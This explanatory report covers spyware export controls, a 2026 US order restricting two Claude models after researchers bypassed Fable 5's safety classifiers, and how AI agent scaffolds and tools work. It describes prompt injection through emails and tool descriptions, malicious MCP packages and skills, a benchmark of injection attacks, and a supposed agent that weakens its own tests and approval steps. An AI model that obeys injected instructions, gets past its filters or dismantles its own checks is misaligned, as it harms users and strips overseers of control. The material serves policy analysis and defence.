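The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries, including the United States and most of Europe, that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods and put those lists into their own law. In 2011, protesters in Egypt found documents in a state security building offering the government FinFisher, a commercial spyware product. Researchers later found it aimed at activists from Bahrain. In December 2013, on a British proposal, the members added controls aimed at the spyware trade.

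The new entries rest on a definition of *intrusion software*. Roughly, this is software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that the program follows outside instructions.

The entries on intrusion software cover the systems, equipment and other software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. A spyware company typically sells a government a control system, which produces a program for each target's phone and then collects what that program sends back. The company needs an export licence for the control system but not for the program on the phone.

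The drafters had practical reasons to regulate the control system rather than the malicious software itself. Malicious software constantly crosses borders, usually without the carrier's knowledge, so a rule on the software would have made every traveller with an infected laptop an exporter. Security companies also exchange samples of it so that they can block it. A control system has a seller, a buyer and a contract, and usually comes with training and support, all of which a licensing office can examine.

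### The researchers' objections

The entry on technology undid much of that careful drafting. Developing software that defeats a device's protections requires knowing where those protections fail. Security researchers look for the same flaws and report them so that the maker of the flawed product can fix them. Under a literal reading, a researcher who privately sent a foreign company a full account of a flaw in its product might be exporting controlled technology.

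In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed a US version of the entries, and the proposal made these fears much worse. It required a licence for exports to every country except Canada and offered almost no exceptions. The department also said the technology entry covered private research into vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. It would normally refuse licences for products with *zero-day* capabilities, which exploit flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

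Companies and researchers sent hundreds of comments, nearly all hostile. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its security staff work in many countries and discuss flaws with one another every day. US export law can also treat a conversation with a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export. Getting a licence takes weeks, but a company may need to fix a serious flaw within days.

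Researchers also objected to the definition. Sergey Bratus and colleagues had argued in 2014 that changing how a program runs is a basic technique of security work, used by both defenders and attackers. Companies hire testers to break into their networks with tools that do much of what an attacker's tools do. Published information was exempt, so a researcher could post a flaw on the open internet, where criminals would see it, with less legal risk than sending it privately to the people who could fix it.

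Some of the harm was already visible where governments had adopted the entries. In 2015 HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's rules were difficult to comply with. Researchers at the contest win prizes for finding flaws, which the organisers then report to manufacturers. One cancelled sponsorship is modest evidence that the rules discouraged security research more widely, but HP was a large company with plenty of lawyers, and smaller organisations would probably have found compliance harder.

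### The 2017 exemptions and the 2021 US rule

The Commerce Department dropped its draft, and in 2016 the United States went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate. In December 2017 they agreed that the technology entries do not apply to *vulnerability disclosure* or *cyber incident response*. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response means exchanging information about an attack with those responsible for dealing with it. The members also exempted software that only delivers updates and does so with the system owner's permission, and narrowed the entries to systems that generate, deliver, or "command and control" intrusion software.

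The exemptions depend on the recipient and the purpose. A researcher who reports a flaw to the manufacturer is exempt, but one who sells the same information to a broker for use in spyware is not. The exemptions also do not change the status of most testing tools, because they apply to technology and not to the systems that use it.

The United States adopted the revised entries in October 2021, and the rule took effect in March 2022. It came with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which allows most sales to most countries. Exporters generally cannot use the exception for:

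- countries under a near-total US embargo
- government customers in a longer list of countries that raise security or proliferation concerns
- private customers in countries such as China and Russia, apart from vulnerability disclosure and incident response
- any sale where the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's permission

Researchers received this version much better than the 2015 draft, which had not used the owner's permission to distinguish hired testers from intruders. Microsoft still objected that companies would have to find out whether each foreign researcher they worked with was acting for a government, but the department kept that condition in its final rule in May 2022.

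### Whether spyware sales fell

The spyware trade continued after export controls were introduced. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, counted at least 74 governments that had contracted with companies for spyware or tools for extracting data from devices between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 56 had bought from firms based in or connected to Israel. The count doesn't measure how many sales the controls prevented, since refused licences and abandoned deals rarely become public.

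Israel isn't a Wassenaar member, but it copies the dual-use list into its own law and licenses spyware exports through its defence ministry. The government approved sales by NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. Greece is a member, and in 2022 its government acknowledged that it had licensed Intellexa to sell the Predator spyware to Madagascar. An export list only gives officials the power to refuse a licence, and in both countries they granted one.

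The entries had some effect where governments did want to refuse exports. In 2016 Italy cancelled the broad export authorisation of the Milan spyware company Hacking Team, so it needed separate approval for each sale outside the European Union. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence, through a company in Bulgaria. FinFisher was insolvent by then, after raids and an investigation, but according to the prosecutors the sale to Turkey had gone through.

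Measures against named companies seem to have hurt more. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on a trade blacklist, which restricts American exports to it. Within weeks, the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that the company might default on its debts, and Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible for its cyber exports from 102 to 37. These effects can't all be attributed to the blacklist, because WhatsApp and Apple were also suing NSO and the press had been reporting on its customers for months.

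### Thresholds and functional descriptions

The MTCR's threshold is very useful because an engineer with the right data can apply it without knowing the buyer's intentions, and governments that disagree can at least argue about technical facts such as fuel consumption. It works as long as dangerous and harmless products differ in size, as they did in 1987, when few people had any peaceful use for a large unmanned aircraft. Once that difference disappeared, the threshold was still easy to apply but no longer identified the dangerous aircraft. The computing-power thresholds in some AI laws face the same risk.

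A functional description such as "intrusion software" goes out of date more slowly than a numerical limit, and a maker can't avoid it by designing a product with a range 10 km below the limit. But it covers everyone who performs the function. People who test networks and people who break into them need many of the same abilities, so the drafters could not separate them by describing the software more carefully. They had to refer to the recipient, the purpose and the owner's permission, which a seller may have to take on trust.

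The two kinds of rule also differ in how easily officials can fix them. The Commerce Department raised its endurance limit for drones by changing one number, while the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement took four years to agree on wording that protected security researchers. But even a number is hard to change when many governments must agree. All 35 MTCR members must consent to a new threshold, and the United States eventually changed how it treats aircraft above the existing one instead.

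Some rules combine a test of function with a numerical threshold. The missile controls also cover certain drones with a spraying system that holds more than 20 litres, whatever their range. They cover spraying systems because these could spread a chemical or biological agent, and the threshold exempts the smallest sprayers. Spyware has no comparable quantity. Vendors price their systems partly by how many phones a customer can monitor at once, but a government could still use a system limited to ten phones to monitor ten journalists.

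## The 2026 export order on two Claude models

In January 2025 the US government tried to control exports of AI models with a numerical threshold, much as it does for drones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) added an entry, 4E091, to its export list for the weights of certain advanced "closed" models, whose developers don't publish the weights. The entry covered models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations, and sending their weights to any country would have required a licence, according to JD Supra.

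A developer can estimate that figure from its own records, so the test would have been easy to apply. But the test counted the computing that went into a model, not what the model could do, and it left out open models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that nobody can practically contain a model's spread once its developer has published the weights.

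No company ever had to comply with entry 4E091, which was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a package that mainly restricted chips. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration told enforcement staff to ignore the whole rule (Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025)). Formal repeal requires another regulation, which BIS didn't publish for 18 months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the rule was still legally in effect (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). The entry was therefore still in the regulations a month later, when the Commerce Department decided to restrict two AI models, but the department relied on other powers.

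### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards included *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that appear to help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)).

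Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report within days of the model's release.

Accounts of what happened next differ. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

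On the evening of Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, the kind of private notice that had earlier restricted Nvidia's chips. The letter required the company to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026)). Foreign persons included foreign nationals in the United States without permanent residence, including those employed by Anthropic.

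Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow bypass.

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick partly reversed the order. He allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" but didn't mention Fable 5 (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026)). On June 30 he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

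### The legal grounds in the letter

The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

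The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It allows BIS to require a licence for any item under its authority if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that he had this risk in mind.

The military-intelligence rule is a poor match for the order because it concerns particular countries, while the order covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its worry, but they called a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". The government could reply that a Chinese agency would be unlikely to sign up under its own name, and would get around a ban limited to China by using a front company in a third country. Western chips have reached Russia by similar routes.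 But if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans, a front company in Delaware would have escaped the order too.

### Whether using a hosted model exports anything

Both powers apply only if something is exported or transferred. A customer who uses Fable 5 sends text to servers that run the model and gets back an answer, but never receives the weights or source code. The dispute is over whether Anthropic has "exported" the model by answering.

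For users abroad, the government needs to show that a model's answer carries a controlled item across the border. For foreign users inside the United States, it relies on the *deemed export* rule, which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's home country. Under a 2016 BIS rule, "theoretical or potential access" to technology isn't a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that treating an exchange of prompts and answers as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch".

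BIS had also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it remotely on an American server, as long as the users cannot download the software or otherwise receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley). Companies throughout the cloud-computing industry relied on those opinions, which BIS had left on its website.

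In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Critics of the order argue that Congress wouldn't need such a law if the department already had the power. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

One argument for the government is that access to a model can gradually give away its technology. In *distillation*, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the form that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct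 human-readable source code from it. The analogy helps Anthropic only with users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad has long counted as an export.

Another possibility is to treat the model's answers as the exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another controlled item. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggests that this definition arguably covers outputs that help someone build or use controlled tools for cyberattacks. This theory avoids the problem that the weights stay in the country, because the answers cross the border. It would also connect the case to the Wassenaar entries on intrusion software, which include technology for developing such software.

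But very few answers contain information of that kind. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. A ban on all foreign use would therefore have to be a precaution against the rare dangerous answer. As Rozenshtein points out, the need for that precaution depends on whether Anthropic's filters work.

Under the published rules, the case against treating ordinary use of a hosted model as an export seems considerably stronger than the case for it. It is strongest for foreign users inside the country, where the rules require an actual release of technology. Relying on a different law wouldn't easily solve the government's problem. Sanctions law already restricts some cloud services to Russia, but it exempts "informational materials", which might well include a model's answers.

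Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer whose employees in Canada could no longer use Fable 5, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the reason for a court to rule quickly.

BIS addressed remote access again in November 2026, this time through a published rule about chips. Companies now need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to firms headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). A data centre that already has the chips may need a licence if it starts serving such customers. Because the rule still regulates the chips,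 BIS didn't have to declare that renting computing power is itself an export.

The same rule deleted entry 4E091, so the export list no longer has an entry for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule had "never been enforced". The new rule doesn't settle whether access to a hosted model is an export.

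### The government's defence and the questions from Congress

Sacks described the order as a last resort. He said that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Officials also had a concern about Mythos 5 that had little to do with the bypass. Semafor reported that they thought Anthropic had given the model to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

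Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order at a House hearing in July. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny the report, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). For technical analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments hadn't formally reviewed the order, because an is-informed letter doesn't require that review.

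Four House members, two from each party, had sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, who had done the technical tests, and whether the department had followed the notice and interagency procedure that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler's later answer about the letter doesn't settle the last question, because Lutnick had used the emerging-technology power as well as the is-informed power.

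The members' most useful question was whether other publicly available models, including open ones, also had the worrying capability. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted and whether other developers would receive similar letters. Companies need these answers to prepare for a rule.

The lack of published criteria also made it hard to rule out a political motive. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. None of this disproves the security concern, but a general rule with a stated test would have given the public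 some way to check it.

### Anthropic's evidence about the bypass

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit.

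Weaker models could do the same work, so Fable 5 added almost no danger in this case, and taking it away protected almost nobody. A Chinese intelligence agency could have used the Chinese model instead.

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but others can repeat a test of this kind, and it got some outside support. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and judged that Amazon's team had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

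The comparison shows only what this technique produced in the reported cases. Officials may have feared that a safeguard with one gap had others, and that a better bypass would unlock everything Mythos 5 could do. Anthropic answered that testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a *universal* jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, and hadn't found one. It also said that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer. If the government requires that no bypass exist, no company could release a strong model.

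Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, along with a band of probably innocent requests that the company calls a safety margin. A bypass that reaches only into this margin can succeed without doing much damage. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than before. It says the Amazon technique reached only into the margin, where the blocked work is mostly routine defence.

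Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. If the remaining chance were 1 percent for each attempt and the attempts were independent, a person who tried 100 times would get through at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic's monitoring is more likely to flag someone who makes a hundred of them. The company also says that the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. But a filter like this mostly makes misuse harder rather than impossible, and the 99 percent figure applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about.

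The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. A programmer trying to fix a security flaw may therefore get a worse answer because the question resembles one an attacker would ask. Security researchers made a similar complaint about the early drafts of the intrusion-software controls.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the filter whose weakness had prompted the order. They may have reached that view only after June 12, and the department hasn't published an evaluation that would show whether they did.

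Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do. The others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. Such a scale would have given Lutnick a reason to wait, or a public reason to act if the jailbreak had been worse.

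### The weights, the access or the safeguard

The order didn't really control the weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a rule on its weights would treat them alike. Yet Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to selected users while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The weights stay on servers the company controls, so a licence requirement for them would mainly affect foreign staff who work with them directly. Rozenshtein warned that it might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

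Legally, the order controlled access to the models, and it did so effectively. Anthropic could withdraw both models everywhere within hours because customers only connected to them remotely. Controlling access works unusually well for a hosted model, but it is useless once a model's weights are public.

The order was also crude. The stated concern was foreign military intelligence, but nationality is a poor guide to who works for a hostile agency. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality anyway, so the order affected everyone, including people using the models to repair software.

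The government wanted the safeguard changed, at least for Fable 5. Officials acted because researchers had got past it, and they lifted the order after Anthropic replaced part of it. The company also promised the government earlier access to major new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, so its main safeguard is Anthropic's choice of customers, which the June 26 letter addressed by attaching a list of approved organisations. Fable 5's classifier and Mythos 5's customer list are both outside the underlying model, which is only one of several places in an AI system where safeguards can be put.

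Export law is an awkward way to regulate a safeguard. It is designed to control who may receive an item, and it has no test for how well a filter must work or how many harmless requests a company may block in the process. Officials can therefore threaten to cut off access without having to say in advance what would satisfy them. Reddie adds that when governments regulate access and use, companies become the gatekeepers because they have to monitor users and judge their intentions.

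An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 sets out a voluntary version of the same arrangement. Developers may give the government access to a strong model up to 30 days before release, then work with officials to choose trusted early users. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and without a public export order. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

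## What the model, the scaffold and the tools each add to an AI agent

Tracing one action from a user's request to its result makes it easier to see what each part of an AI agent does and where a safeguard such as Fable 5's filter could go.

### One changed address

Suppose a sales manager types, "Update Ms Okafor's delivery address to the one in her latest email." OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the company's September 2026 model, lists updating customer records among the chores it can take on. But the model has no direct connection to the mailbox or the customer database, so the work goes back and forth:

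1. The scaffold assembles a long piece of text and sends it to the model. The text contains the company's standing instructions, the manager's request and a description of each available tool.
2. The model returns a short structured message that names a tool, such as "search email", and gives the search terms. The scaffold runs the search and adds the email to the text.
3. The model returns another message, which names the tool "update customer" and gives a customer number and the new address. Nothing in the database has changed yet.
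4. The scaffold compares the proposed call with its permission rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has rules that allow an action, deny it or ask the user first.
5. If the rules permit the call, the scaffold passes it to the tool, a small program that turns it into a request to the database. The tool attaches a credential, a secret code that identifies the manager's account.
6. The database service, which another company may run, checks that the credential is valid and that the account may edit customer records. It then overwrites the old address and sends a confirmation, which the model uses to write its reply to the manager.

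The scaffold checks whether the agent may do this without asking, and the service checks whether the account may do it at all. Neither checks whether the address is correct.

The credential may also allow much more than the task needs. If the manager's account can delete records, the agent could have deleted thousands with the same credential. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises.

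The email in step 2 is a weak point because the model receives it and the manager's request as parts of one text. An outsider could send an email with an instruction to export the customer list, and the model might act on it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a vulnerability of this kind in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Users had connected Cursor to databases run by the company Supabase, and the agent could use its authority to follow instructions in text that a stranger had submitted.

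The form of an agent's action affects how well anyone can check it. Some agents move a mouse and click, which lets them operate almost any program. But a click at a certain point on the screen gives the scaffold very little information, even when it confirms a deletion. A call to "delete customer" names the operation, so a company can easily block it with a rule and find it later in a log. Chen and colleagues point out that such calls also tend to carry more authority, so each mistake can do more damage.

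A scaffold may also run the agent in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. Gertler and colleagues treat sandboxes and permissions as separate safeguards because each can fail while the other works. An agent can destroy files inside an intact sandbox if the permission rules are too loose, and permission rules cannot contain a program that has escaped the sandbox.

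Outsiders often can't tell which of these safeguards a product has. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about agents, including research papers and technical manuals. Of these, 40 clearly described access to tools and 37 clearly described activity logs. Only six clearly showed where a person or a rule could stop an action, and two showed how to repair a mistake. These counts measure disclosure, not safety, because developers may have controls they don't describe. The sample also favoured detailed documents.

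### The Model Context Protocol and public registries

Scaffold makers used to write a separate connector for every outside service, so *m* scaffolds and *n* services needed up to *m* × *n* connectors. If everyone uses a common format, each scaffold and each service needs only one connector, or *m* + *n* in total. For 10 scaffolds and 200 services, the maximum falls from 2,000 to 210.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is the most widely used common format for connecting tools to AI agents. A service provider or a volunteer writes an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. When a scaffold connects, the server sends each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it requires. The scaffold adds these descriptions to the model's input and messages the server whenever the model selects one of its tools.

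The protocol makes tools easy to connect, but it doesn't ensure that a tool does what its description says or that a particular use of it is wise. The model receives tool descriptions as text, so a malicious author can put instructions in a description and influence the agent before it uses the tool.

People find MCP servers and other extensions in public registries, which work somewhat like app stores. Some extensions are *skills*, folders of instructions and small programs that a scaffold loads for a particular kind of task. Many registries let almost anyone publish, so they grow quickly but also attract criminals.

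In September 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a package in npm, a large public registry of JavaScript code. The package let an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial email service, but Postmark had not made it. The first 15 versions worked as advertised. The next version added a line of code that secretly copied every email to an address the author controlled. The package had about 1,600 downloads, but automated systems account for some downloads, so it probably had fewer users.

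A review of the first version would have found nothing wrong. Gertler and colleagues call this kind of attack a *rug pull*, in which a tool changes after someone has vetted it but is still trusted. The author removed the package from npm, but copies already installed kept working.

In early 2026, researchers at Koi checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and judged 341 of them, about 12 percent, to be malicious. Of those, 335 apparently came from one campaign. Many of the malicious skills told users to install a supposed prerequisite that was really password-stealing software. These skills could do harm without any flaw in the model, because the user followed the instructions.

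An extension's name is a poor guide to what an agent can do with it, which makes it hard for a registry to classify extensions as dangerous or safe. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a framework from Singapore's government technology agency, observe that many different tools do the same job and that a single tool can do many jobs. For example, the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, can both read proposed changes and alter the code. The framework recommends rules for capabilities, such as running code or making payments, whichever tool provides them. Export officials had a similar reason for controlling unnamed aircraft parts by a general test instead of listing part numbers.

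### Gains without retraining

In 2023 Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and two colleagues tried to put tools, scaffolds, better prompts and similar additions on one scale. They expressed each improvement as a *compute-equivalent gain*, meaning how many times more computing a developer would have needed in training to get the same result. If P(C) is the performance of a model trained with C operations, an addition has a gain of k when

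performance with the addition = P(k × C)

Suppose a model scores 40 percent on a test by itself and 50 percent with a scaffold. If reaching 50 percent without the scaffold would have taken five times as much training computing, the scaffold's gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the additions they surveyed had gains above 5 and some above 20. The additions were also cheap to develop, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

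These estimates suggest a difficulty for rules based on training compute, such as the export entry that applied to models trained with 10^26 operations. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall below that threshold, but an addition with a gain of 5 would make it perform like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26, which is above it. However, the gain applies only to the task on which researchers measured it, and an addition that helps with arithmetic may do nothing for computer security.

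Later comparisons have found that scaffolds sometimes make a very large difference. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 percent of a set of programming problems with little effort put into the scaffold and 62.2 percent with a lot. Gertler and colleagues report a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2 percent of 50 mobile-app programming tasks in the open-source scaffold OpenCode and 12 percent in Cursor. That sixfold difference is between one task and six, and the two scaffolds may have used different amounts of computing.

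Starace ran a more controlled test with three scaffolds, five models and 139 questions from GAIA. This benchmark for general assistants requires web searches, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, ran only the basic agent loop. The second had the model write a complete plan before starting. The third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, with the same model in every role.

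The largest gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure excludes runs that crashed because of a software defect, and the gap falls to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. The best of three scores will nearly always beat the worst by a few points by chance, so the scaffold may have made almost no difference to GPT-5.5.

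Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions Opus 4.7 gained more from the elaborate scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did. Part of the gap may come from the tools, since ReAct had a web browser where the other scaffolds had a search tool. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, though many users would leave it on.

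### When the scaffold added little

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's *time horizon*. The 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that the agent is expected to complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert would need (METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR normally uses two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, other copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

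Critics thought these scaffolds understated what agents could do. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that much of the recent improvement in practice had come from the coding scaffolds Claude Code and Codex, not from better models. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into these two scaffolds and tuned them for their own models.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code with ReAct, and Codex with Triframe, and found no significant difference in either case. The comparison used bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the results at random. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the resamples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent with GPT-5.

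Claude Code and Codex usually work with a person who checks in and corrects them, but METR's tests have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work, though there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to its checklist after the plan had turned out badly. METR also considered whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, the units of text a model processes, but raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result.

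A good general loop probably already supplies most of what a strong model needs for these tasks, so a more elaborate one adds little. A bad loop could still hurt performance.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the cost of losing notes

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much worse a model can perform when its scaffold discards information. The benchmark, from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of small unfamiliar games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. Humans can solve all the games.

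ARC Prize has two setups. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down as it plays. The adapted one uses features that the model's provider designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The adapted setup contains no hints about the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

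| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapted setup was also cheaper at every effort level. At maximum effort, the run cost about $17,300, compared with about $26,100 on the standard setup. The model lost its earlier reasoning on the standard setup, so it probably had to work out the same things again.

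The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also did better on the adapted setup, scoring 100 percent against 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same weakness in July, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on the same two features for it.

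The standard setup lets readers compare models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapted setup is closer to what a paying customer can get. Someone judging whether a model is dangerous should care more about the higher of the two results, because a determined user will look for the setup that works best.

It can also be hard to say where the model ends and the scaffold begins. In a third setup, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code. For one maze game, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, fight guards and predict patrols. A model might therefore build the same tools that a developer had left out to keep the scaffold weak.

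Agents can also alter their own safeguards through a series of changes that may each look minor to a reviewer who sees only one. Gertler and colleagues give the example of an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a tool permission to change files, and finally turns off the approval step for that tool.

### Safety rankings that change with the scaffold

The scaffold also affects how often an agent falls for an attack. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) built 128 test cases in which an agent meets a malicious instruction while doing an ordinary job, for example in an email, a setup guide or an extension's description. They ran each case three times in 14 combinations of model and scaffold, using simulated accounts and payments. An attack counted as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted, even if it also finished the job.

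Attack success ranged from 12.6 percent to 80.9 percent. Four of the models ran in all three scaffolds, with these rates of attack success:

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
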